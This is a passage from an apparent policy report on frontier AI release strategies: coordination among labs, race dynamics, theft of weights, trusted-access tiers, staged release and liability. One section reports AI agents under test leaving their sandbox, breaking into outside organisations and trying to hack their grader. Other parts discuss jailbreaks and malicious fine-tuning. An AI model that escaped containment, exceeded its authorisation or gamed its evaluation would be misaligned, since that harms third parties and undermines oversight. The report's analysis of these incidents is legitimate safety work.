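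Labs can reduce the problem by sharing their evidence, though they may still disagree afterwards. Each lab can also raise its own threshold for release by asking what it would mean if every other lab had looked at a similar model and decided to wait. In one version of the calculation, the true value of release and the errors in estimating it both typically vary by about one unit. A lab with one peer should then release only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 units, and a lab with three peers only if its estimate exceeds 1 unit.

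Alternatively, the labs can vote on whether to release. In the five-lab example, a majority would approve a bad release only if at least three labs made the same mistake, and the chance of that is about 6%. Bostrom and colleagues give a precedent for deciding jointly. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar the following February, which produced guidelines for doing the work safely. But the microbiologists weren't selling a product, and they lost far less from a few months' delay than an AI company would.

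The main objection is that, historically, people who acted against the wishes of their peers have done a lot of good. Bostrom and his co-authors cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. The online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises their admission that history does not clearly support them. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past were often too deferential, so a push towards acting alone may have corrected for that. The second reply works well here because AI companies have strong commercial reasons to release their models, which leaves no general timidity for the curse to correct.

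### How a race affects caution

The unilateralist's curse applies even without competition. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the danger that competition adds.

In it, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e measures enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

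Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds risk, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1.

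If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins and takes just enough risk to keep the second from overtaking it. It chooses s = Δ/e (again with a maximum of 1), where Δ is its lead in capability, so below that maximum its level of care is proportional to its lead.

These are the chances of disaster that follow from the formulas if μ is 2:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
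|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them increase the danger. More surprisingly, information can increase it too, because a team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to take risks it would not take if it didn't know. This is a slight problem for outside evaluation, since Anthropic's competitors could also read METR's published estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy also undermines the trust teams need to agree to slow down.

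The percentages have no meaning outside the model, and several of its assumptions fit the AI industry badly. In the model, the race has one winner and one prize, but real companies release AI systems every few weeks and share the market. Only the winner's precautions matter in the model, but in practice a developer well behind the leader can do harm by publishing weights. Every precaution in the model slows a company down, but some real ones, such as better account checks, have little effect on how fast a company can train its next system. Holding back a release does slow a company down, however, and the idea that a company can be only as cautious as its lead allows also appears in companies' written policies.

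### What companies promise to do if a rival doesn't wait

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced a clause under which OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the other developer's.

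The exception that replaced Anthropic's original pause pledge in February 2026 is broader. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, citing Axios, the company would delay dangerous AI only while it believed it had "a significant lead". Google DeepMind took a related position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, arguing that some precautions protect society only if every relevant developer takes them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too.

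These clauses are partly reasonable. Once an equivalent model without safeguards is freely available, a company that withholds its own model prevents very little misuse. OpenAI's clause applies in roughly that situation. Anthropic's exception, as reported, can apply much earlier, when a rival has caught up but has released nothing, or has released a model with safeguards as good as Anthropic's. Withholding the model could still prevent harm in those cases.

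The argument also applies only to misuse, where one more source of help adds little if a criminal can get the same help elsewhere. A model that tends to exceed its instructions adds a new danger when it is released, however many badly behaved models other companies already sell. Neither clause, as worded here, distinguishes between these two dangers.

The company itself decides whether the conditions are met, and it can change them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the clause may be changed or removed.

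### Does restraint spread to other companies?

If careful companies wait and less careful ones don't, the less careful ones gain customers, money and eventually the lead. The next dangerous model might then come from a developer with weaker safeguards. People who make this argument conclude that a careful company does more good by keeping the lead.

Amodei accepts that competition can drive safety standards down, but thinks a company can also pull them up. He calls this the "Race to the Top", and his main example is hiring. When new employees chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. Responsible practices can also spread through legislation, since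 lawmakers can more easily require what several companies already do.

Amodei admits that leading gives a company more influence but also speeds up the whole field. thezvi argues that Anthropic encourages its rivals both to copy its safety practices and to race towards much more powerful AI, which is a bad bargain if the practices are inadequate. He adds that a company could set an example from second place, which Amodei partly concedes. thezvi is also wary of the hiring evidence, because a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may name a safety practice that had little to do with the decision.

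Events in autumn 2026 give some support to both views. OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence then recommended similar steps for the whole industry. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports that Google, too, would restrict a cybersecurity version of Gemini 4 Neon to trusted defenders, as happened with the first version of Mythos.

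These practices burden developers less than a long delay does, and delays have spread less. Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November, the same month Anthropic announced that it was holding back new models. Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks and replaced one that was about seven weeks old. In *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, Google says the model ranks third on a widely used index of general ability. Anthropic, by contrast, spoke of "costly delays", Scripps News reports.

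That is evidence that rivals keep selling while one company waits, but not that they are less careful. By Google's own assessment, Neon has the same protections against severe misuse as Carbon, its model for the hardest projects. The evidence on Meta and the Chinese developers is mixed. A PYMNTS headline in August contrasted OpenAI slowing down with Meta speeding up. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 that summer, soon after OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their training, but it first took two weeks to improve the safeguards.

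OpenAI and Anthropic, the two American companies that paused, each acted after incidents with their own models, and each would probably have tightened its procedures whatever the other did. Their pauses are therefore weak evidence of imitation, although they were disclosed close together. OpenAI disclosed its pause in August, and in September *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic as the second leading lab to reveal one. So far, there is fairly good evidence that one company's restraint leads others to copy its monitoring or its outside evaluators, but little sign that it leads them to postpone a release.

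### Why companies can't simply agree to wait

The obvious solution is for all the developers to agree on a delay, but that could look very much like an agreement between rivals to limit what they sell, which competition law generally prohibits. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging, and will require government support".

Companies can legally decide independently to wait and announce that they are doing so, which is roughly what Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026. Such announcements give rivals a reason to think they could also wait without falling too far behind, but no assurance that anyone will keep waiting. Any company can undermine the delay by releasing a model.

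A government could solve both problems by permitting certain agreements or by imposing the same delay on everyone. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI put different weight on government action. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development, and planned to work with others on making a pause credible. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", had to set the rules and safeguards.

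But a national rule applies only within one country. Bostrom and colleagues warn that if each country decides for itself, the unilateralist's curse applies to countries too, and the one with the most favourable view of a technology is the most likely to allow it. Amodei argues against stopping development altogether partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. thezvi thinks that Amodei underestimates the American lead over China and that the United States has other ways to slow China down. If thezvi is right, American companies could jointly delay for longer than Amodei suggests without China overtaking them, though they would still need legal permission to arrange the delay among themselves.

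### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets far more than an intruder who gains access to an account. Anthropic could cut off the people who used Mythos without permission in April, but a developer cannot cut off someone running a stolen copy. The thief can also remove the safeguards, as with published weights, and avoids the cost of developing the model.

Running a frontier model takes a lot of computing power, so a government or a competitor could do more with a stolen copy than a small criminal group could. But a small group could sell or publish the copy, and publishing it would immediately make the model available to everyone, despite the delay.

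Theft during a hold is especially damaging. The developer is withholding the model because nobody else has anything comparable, so a thief would have a capability that most defenders lacked. The stolen version might also be more dangerous than the eventual release if the developer has not finished training it to refuse harmful requests. An earlier theft gives the thief a longer lead. If the developer is six months ahead, a thief who gets the file after one month has it five months before everyone waiting for a free equivalent, compared with one month if the theft happens after five.

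The risk of theft adds up over a hold. If, to use invented numbers, a thief has a 1% chance each month of copying the weights, the chance of a theft is about 2% over two months and almost 9% (1 − 0.99⁹) over nine. If the developer improves its security after two months and cuts the monthly risk to 0.3%, the nine-month chance falls to about 4%. The true monthly risk is unknown, and developers have good reasons not to publish their own estimates.

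The model file can be stolen whether or not the developer delays the release. Releasing the model may even increase the risk, since hosting a popular model can put copies in more data centres. But a long hold gives a thief more months to take a capability that the public doesn't yet have. A withheld model is therefore not safely locked away, especially if staff and outside testers use it every day.

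Postponing the training, as Anthropic did in November, avoids the problem while the delay lasts. OpenAI already had a model to protect when it slowed Astra in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that during Astra's development the company began introducing stronger protection and encryption of the weights, and tighter limits on the networks and tools that its most capable models could use.

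### Harm from models under test

Delaying general release does even less to prevent harm that a model causes while it is still inside the company. Between May and September 2026, models from four large developers turned out to have accessed other organisations' systems without permission during tests. KTVU lists the incidents with their dates.

The best-known case is the break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was testing how well a group of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, could hack. The agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's data-processing systems, which nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the program that graded their performance. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and about a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. An unreleased model took part, but Astra did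 not.

The other companies' cases came out over the next two months. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its Muse models had hacked another company. Meta blamed a faulty configuration that had given the model internet access during a test conducted by the outside firm Irregular. On 18 September, only after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, Google reported that a Gemini model had got into three companies in May.

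It isn't always clear whose model was involved in an incident. On 28 September, the research lab Transluce described attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. The agents behaved similarly to OpenAI agents in earlier incidents, but Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

The known damage was small. Amodei writes that nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and that the economic damage was minimal, though the incident did lead to lawsuits. This is fairly credible, because a smaller incident weakens his argument for a slowdown. But he thinks the outcome depended on how capable the agents were, and he fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast has no published method, so it should carry much less weight than the incidents themselves. Still,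 a developer can't rely on the agents' limited ability as a safeguard, since its next model will probably be more capable.

None of these break-ins required a customer, and a developer that delays general release usually keeps testing the model. It may even test more, to get evidence that the model is ready. Tests of dangerous abilities can also be riskier than ordinary use. To find out what a model can do, testers may switch off the usual safeguards and give it difficult targets. They then rely on the closed test environment to contain it.

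A developer can stop the tests, but it then learns less about the model. Axios reports that in the summer Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests of them. It also stopped some of the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. These pauses probably made another break-in less likely while they lasted, but Anthropic needed cybersecurity tests to decide whether its models were safe to release.

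Better containment and monitoring let a developer keep testing. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that isolated test environments were not enough for highly capable models. By November it was monitoring most internal and external uses of its models, including all internal work in which a model could use tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* accordingly treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own protections. Monitoring protects outsiders from the first day of testing, although it may not catch everything and a developer still has to react before an agent does damage.

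A hold on general release does limit one kind of misbehaviour. A model that tends to exceed its instructions will do so more often with millions of users than with a few thousand employees, so the hold prevents the incidents that customers' tasks would have caused. Employees' tasks can still cause incidents, and may cause more if the company uses the withheld model heavily to build its successor. Anthropic limited internal use in November to address this problem, and a company could adopt similar limits on internal use of a model already on sale.

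## What lies between full release and no release?

A developer can release a model to a few people first, block some of its functions, or let customers receive its results without using it directly. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all combined several of these options, because hospitals, banks and researchers can't benefit from a model that a company keeps entirely to itself.

### What people outside the lab lose

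When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, JPMorganChase was the only bank among its launch partners. Other large American banks soon began testing the model, but some European banks got no access. Brett Goldstein argued in the *New York Times* that Mythos put individuals and small teams at a disadvantage in cybersecurity. A small bank faces many of the same attackers as a large one but has fewer people to look for flaws.

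The choice of partners also affects competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos. Anthropic's named launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products. If the model helps them find flaws that their rivals miss, customers have a reason to switch to them, however good the rivals' engineers are.

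TecnoAndroid's *Google Fairwind Program*, a commentary on Google's scheme for trusted defenders, objects that a company decides privately who may defend themselves with the best tools. It points out that no European rule requires the company to publish its criteria, explain a rejection or hear an appeal. It also argues that the harm spreads beyond those left out, since an attacker who breaks into a small supplier can then reach its customers.

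Restricting the public version of a model also deprives medical researchers of help. In June Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had sped up parts of its scientists' drug design work about tenfold, and that nine of the 14 proteins they targeted yielded strong candidates. Customers of Fable 5, the public version, mostly go without this help because an older model answers most of their biology questions. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* quotes Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, mocking the arrangement: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you."

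The loss is only the value Mythos adds over the older model. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos's molecular biology hypotheses to those of the older Opus models about 80% of the time. Anthropic sells both models, and a preferred hypothesis still needs much more work before it could lead to a medicine, but the difference between the models is probably real.

Those who favour secrecy reply that Mythos would help an attacker as much as it helps a bank. The same is true in biology. Anthropic asked several models to predict how a genetic change would affect the way a virus's outer shell assembles, a skill that is useful for designing gene therapies. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, even though Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Someone trying to design a dangerous virus could use the same skill.

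Outsiders also benefit when others have access. A bank without Mythos still receives the repaired version of Firefox, though nobody repairs the software the bank wrote for itself. The security company Wiz uses Google's Gemini 4 Argon to scan critical public infrastructure for free. Google says the model found a critical flaw in healthcare software used by hospitals worldwide (Help Net Security, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, 2026), but did not say whether anyone had fixed it.

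European Central Bank president Christine Lagarde praised Anthropic for limiting access, even though European banks were among those left out. Her position makes sense if the alternative is a general release without safeguards. But the argument for secrecy is a much stronger reason to keep an attack tool from the public than to give it to some banks and not others.

### From closed to open

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the release of GPT-2 at OpenAI, described a six-level scale of release. A system can be fully closed, released gradually, hosted on the developer's website, available to other companies' software through a programming interface, downloadable, or fully open. Towards the open end, more outsiders can study the system and check the developer's claims about it, but the developer has less control over how people use it.

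Toby Shevlane's 2022 paper *Structured Access* argues for a middle course between full release and no release, in which developers let people use an AI system without handing it over. The developer has to restrict how people use the system and stop them from modifying or copying it to get around the restrictions. Shevlane argues that this works best when the model runs on the developer's servers, as nearly all the frontier models in this report do.

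Hosting also lets a developer look for attacks spread over many conversations. A criminal who splits a job into harmless-looking pieces may get past a classifier that checks one request at a time, but the pieces may look suspicious together. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all traffic with its Mythos-class models for 30 days so that it could look for such attacks.

Businesses with confidential data disliked this rule. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a replacement in which the records stay in storage the customer controls, and the customer's own staff normally do any human review. This protects privacy and should still catch a hacker who has stolen an employee's password, but it is less reassuring if the customer is the one misusing the model.

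Hosting alone doesn't stop jailbreaks or distillation. The developer can withdraw a hosted model at any time, as Anthropic did when it took Fable 5 offline in June, but it can't take back answers the model has already given.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model. Anthropic put Fable on general sale and restricted access to Mythos, and it handles requests to the two differently before they reach the model.

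When a customer writes to Fable 5, classifiers check whether the request involves cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model by distillation. Fable answers unless they flag the request, in which case the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers and Anthropic tells the customer. pharmaphorum, citing *Wired*, reports that Anthropic first planned to reroute some requests without telling anyone. That would have been a poor design for honest users, who could have mistaken a weaker model's answer for the best available one.

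Anthropic lifts the cybersecurity safeguards for approved cyber defenders. It planned a separate version for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones, since a vaccine researcher doesn't need to write attack software. Separate versions give each group only the risky functions its work requires.

If the classifiers work, a criminal who pays for Fable gets no more help with hacking than he would from Opus 4.8, which was already on sale, so releasing Fable adds almost no risk. Anthropic found that Fable performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, while Mythos 5 was far better than both at developing exploits. The design also assumes that Opus 4.8 is safe enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, but Opus 4.8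 easily found the flaws in the demonstration that led the US government to stop Fable.

The weak point is that Fable still has the dangerous skills. A universal jailbreak, one that works for almost any request, would give whoever knew the method access to what Mythos can do. Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for finding one, and more than 1,000 hours of testing produced none. But the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of tests. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks, and aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can react before anyone uses them widely.

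A developer can release a model that never had the dangerous skill, so that a jailbreak has nothing to unlock. Anthropic did this to some extent when it held back certain AI research skills in training Fable 5.2. But the developer then has to train a second model if it wants to give defenders a strong version. Leaving the skill out may also weaken related skills that customers want.

### How often do the safeguards stop harmless work?

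Anthropic said in June that Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes requests Anthropic meant to stop, so it doesn't measure how often the safeguards blocked requests wrongly. The rate also varies widely between customers, from novelists who might never notice the safeguards to biologists who would trigger them in almost every session.

Anthropic has since reported improvements for each version:

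| Version | Compared with | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, September | Fable 5 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool |
| Fable 5.1, September | Fable 5 at launch | 85% fewer interventions on harmless questions about basic biology and medicine |
| Fable 5.2, November | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks |

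If the two cybersecurity figures were comparable, Fable 5.2 would block about 16% as much as the first version (0.4 × 0.4). This is only a rough guide, because the September figure covers Claude Code and the November figure also covers other products. None of these figures measures what share of the remaining blocks are mistakes.

Part of the September improvement came from a rule change. Anthropic began to let Fable 5.1 find flaws in software, but still not write exploits for them. Anthropic also kept rerouting requests for penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission) and for finding flaws in a program without its source code. Requiring source code favours defenders, who usually have it for their own software, over attackers, who often don't.

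The timing suggests another justification for loosening the restriction. By September anyone could download GLM-5.3, which was nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting flaws. Blocking people from using Fable to find flaws therefore prevented less harm than it had in June, but it hindered honest programmers just as much. Restrictions on a public version ought to loosen as equivalent models become available.

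Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, deliberately keeping some over-blocking, because the model was better at hacking than its predecessor. Its classifiers were still more likely to intervene than those on Opus 5. Research biology also remained mostly closed to ordinary customers. Help Net Security reports that with Fable 5.2, Opus 5 answers those questions.

### Who counts as a trusted user?

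Trusted access means that a developer checks who the users are and gives the approved ones functions that it keeps from everyone else. It is meant for work where a classifier can't tell attackers from defenders. At first Anthropic chose the users of Mythos itself. Since October 2026 security professionals have been able to apply, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

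| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming suspected flaws | Authorised break-ins, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
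| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work.

Red Team Access requires more evidence. A testing company can show, for example, a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller company without either can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, employs two testers with suitable certificates, and supplies a redacted document from a recent job. The company must also declare that it runs background checks on staff and controls their devices.

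Existing members of Project Glasswing moved to the top tier. Anthropic reviews other applications for that tier together with the US government. Every applicant, even one that runs a power grid, has to show that it is authorised to attack such systems and that the middle tier doesn't cover its work.

Every tier bars extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and attacks that cause physical damage. Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems, so a security company needs separate permission to use the model for its clients.

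These rules address much of the complaint about Mythos. A volunteer who maintains open-source software can now apply in his own name and hope for an answer within two days. A rejected applicant can try again after a week. But Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion, and an applicant who thinks a decision was unfair can only apply to Anthropic again.

Identity checks deter people who don't want the developer to know who they are. They do little against an approved employee who turns criminal, or a thief who takes over an approved account, as the unauthorised use of Mythos in April showed. The limit of 75 or 25 users reduces both dangers. Applicants themselves declare that they meet some of the security conditions, and a careless organisation might do so too readily. If Anthropic discovers misuse, it can cut off the user, but the user keeps any exploit he has already written.

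OpenAI uses a similar system. Axios reports that OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.5 for finding bugs, studying malware and learning how attacks work. It later reserved GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking functions for a small group.

Google's Fairwind Program began on 2 September 2026. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, describes it as a limited access programme for governments and trusted partners. It started with more than 650 partners, over three times as many as Glasswing had in June, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Unveils Fairwind Programme With Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber*. Google gives priority to government agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms. Only partners' internal security teams may use the model, and Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* adds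 that partners may not share or resell their access. Giving priority to large institutions protects many people per partner, but leaves smaller organisations, such as a small town's water company, dependent on others for protection.

### Results without access to the model

Many small organisations have nobody who could use Mythos well, even if they were approved. For them, Anthropic has a different arrangement, in which Mythos works in the background and they see only its output, such as a security alert or a suggested fix.

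Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from a user who can talk to the model directly and steer it towards something harmful. A hospital employee who receives a finished repair cannot ask the model for an exploit. In August, Anthropic began running its code scanner, Claude Security, on Mythos 5. The scanner lists each flaw it finds in a customer's code, rates its severity and suggests a repair, which a person has to approve. Large business customers can use it without joining the verification programme.

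This stops most deliberate misuse by customers while keeping much of the defensive value. However, a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker. Claude Security is meant for code the customer owns, but anyone can copy an open-source project and submit it as their own, and the scanner would show them where to attack it. They would still have to write the exploit with another tool. The developer can close the service at any time but can't erase the lists people have saved.

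A scanner also can't replace the model for open-ended work. A researcher who wants to follow up a strange result needs to ask questions nobody planned for, and this arrangement prevents that.

### Staged release and Gemini 4 Argon

Google combined trusted access with a staged release when it announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. It first gave Fairwind's defenders and its own teams a version without the usual restrictions on hacking. Meanwhile, it had internal and external teams attack the public version's safeguards, and adjusted them with help from early testers.

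Wider access followed on 13 October, when *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) was published. The page's title describes the model as available "for everyone", but people with free accounts still had to wait, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Requiring payment discourages some casual abuse and gives the company a billing record, though Google may simply have wanted the income.

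The restricted stage lasted 13 days, compared with nine weeks for Mythos. Open-source maintainers took an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw that Anthropic had reported, so Google's defenders had little time to get repairs to the public. A stage that short is more useful for correcting a classifier that blocks too much or finding an obvious jailbreak.

A staged release helps with problems that appear as more people use the model. It helps less against determined attackers, because the first users are usually people the developer trusts, and they may never try what a criminal would. The developer can pause between stages or return to an earlier one as long as the model stays on its servers. The developer must also be willing to do so, which is harder after promising customers a date.

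### Limits on volume and region

A developer can limit how much each customer uses a model. This works against misuse that needs many requests, such as sending phishing messages or scanning thousands of websites for flaws, but not against someone who needs one good answer about a pathogen.

Criminals can get around volume limits by opening more accounts. If each account may send 200 requests a day, a gang that wants 100,000 phishing messages a day, at one request each, needs 500 accounts. Anthropic says that companies copying its models by distillation use thousands of fake accounts, so 500 would not be unusual. Volume limits therefore need identity checks as well. The limits are easy to change later, but they also restrict a hospital that wants to scan all its software in a weekend.

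Regional limits keep a model from countries where the developer can't vet customers or doesn't trust the government. At its release in September, Mythos 5.1 went only to a set of American organisations, while Anthropic worked with the US government to extend access to others in the US and abroad. A developer can easily enforce such a limit against an honest company with a registered address, but a criminal can disguise his location or use an account in a permitted country. An attack launched from a permitted country can also hit a target anywhere.

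The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June shows what can happen when access is limited by nationality. It barred anyone who wasn't a US national from using the models, wherever they were. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for all customers, including Americans, and began restoring Mythos to some American organisations two weeks later. The order was reversible, but defenders who had depended on Mythos had to do without it for those two weeks.

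### Early access for governments

Governments can use early access to protect their own systems or to test a model before its release, as in the AI Security Institute's work on jailbreaks. Google took part in a voluntary American process for giving the government access before release. For defence, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, received Mythos in June.

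Government testers with early access to a model may know about threats that the company doesn't, and can privately warn power companies or banks. But early access protects against misuse after release only if the developer fixes what the testers find or the government uses the warning to strengthen defences.

A state may also want the model for its own attacks. The National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency that both protects and breaks into computer systems, was reportedly using Mythos in April, even though its parent department had blacklisted Anthropic. The purpose isn't publicly known. An agency that discovers a flaw can report it or keep it for espionage, and the developer may never learn which it chose. The agency would still know about the flaw if its access to the model later ended.

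### Open weights and OpenAI's delay in 2025

Publishing the weights gives outsiders the most freedom. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone, a researcher can study how it works inside, and no company can withdraw it. But the developer permanently gives up control of the model.

OpenAI had planned to publish gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in mid-July 2025. On 11 July Sam Altman announced a delay for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about three weeks late. An earlier postponement, in June, was for research reasons rather than safety.

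Anyone could train gpt-oss further once it was released, so testing it only as OpenAI intended people to use it would have missed the main danger. OpenAI therefore tried to make the model as dangerous as possible before releasing it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe this malicious fine-tuning in their 2025 paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For biology, they rewarded the model for success at tasks related to creating a biological threat and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it in a programming environment on contests that involve breaking into a system to find hidden text.

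The altered model did worse in both fields than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger. It may have been slightly better at biology than the open-weight models people could already download, but it didn't substantially advance what was available. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

The comparison with o3 tests whether the model could be severely dangerous at all, and the comparison with other open models measures how much risk it adds to what is already available. A developer needs both, because small increases can add up, as with the successive versions of GPT-2.

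This test is much better suited to open weights than ordinary safety testing, but it only estimates the worst case. Another team might have better data, or find a more effective way to train the same model a year later. OpenAI also set the threshold and ran the test itself. If the model were hosted, OpenAI could correct a mistake after release.

Mythos 5 would almost certainly fail such a test. Anthropic judged that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and nobody had yet tried to make it more dangerous. All the realistic choices for a model at that level keep the weights on the developer's servers. Releasing a restricted public version, combined with trusted access and a background scanner, preserves much more of the benefit than withholding the model, but this approach depends on how well the safeguards and identity checks work.

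| Option | Protection | Benefit kept | Reversible? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Reveals problems before everyone has access | All of it, but later for most people | Yes, while the model is hosted | Early users may not act like attackers |
| Access through the developer's servers | Monitoring, blocking and closing accounts | Most uses | Yes, except for answers already given | Jailbreaks and distillation |
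| Weaker public version | Blocks or removes selected dangerous skills | Most ordinary uses | Yes, while the model is hosted | A jailbreak may unlock blocked skills, and honest specialists lose out |
| Trusted access | Keeps risky functions from unknown users | High for approved users | Yes, except for exploits and knowledge already gained | Stolen accounts, dishonest insiders and unfair exclusion |
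| Results without access to the model | Prevents users from steering the model | Repairs and alerts, but no open-ended work | Yes, except for results already saved | A list of flaws can guide an attacker |
| Limits on volume | Slows misuse on a large scale | Most small-scale uses | Yes | Fake accounts, and no effect on a single dangerous answer |
| Limits on region | Excludes customers in some places | Full in permitted regions, none elsewhere | Yes | Disguised locations and attacks across borders |
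| Early access for governments | Independent tests and advance warning | Public defence, but little direct use by others | Access yes, knowledge no | The state may keep flaws for its own attacks |
| Open weights | Only what testing before release can provide | The most freedom to use and study the model | No | Anyone can remove the safeguards |

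## Who is legally responsible when a released model is misused?

A person who uses an AI model to commit a crime is legally responsible for it. Whether the developer must also compensate the victims is unsettled. In 2026 many victims and several governments sued OpenAI over crimes by users of ChatGPT, but by early December no court had decided whether the company was liable for any of those crimes.

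Most of these claims rest on negligence, the general law of carelessness, which varies somewhat among American states. Some also allege that ChatGPT is a defective product or a public nuisance.

### The four parts of a negligence claim

Suppose a criminal uses a hosted model to write a program that shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. To win a negligence claim against the developer, the patient's family has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

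A duty of care is an obligation to avoid injuring others through carelessness. People generally owe one for their own actions, but they usually have no duty to control a stranger or warn others about him. The family will therefore argue that the developer acted, because its model wrote the program, while the developer will argue that it only failed to stop somebody else.

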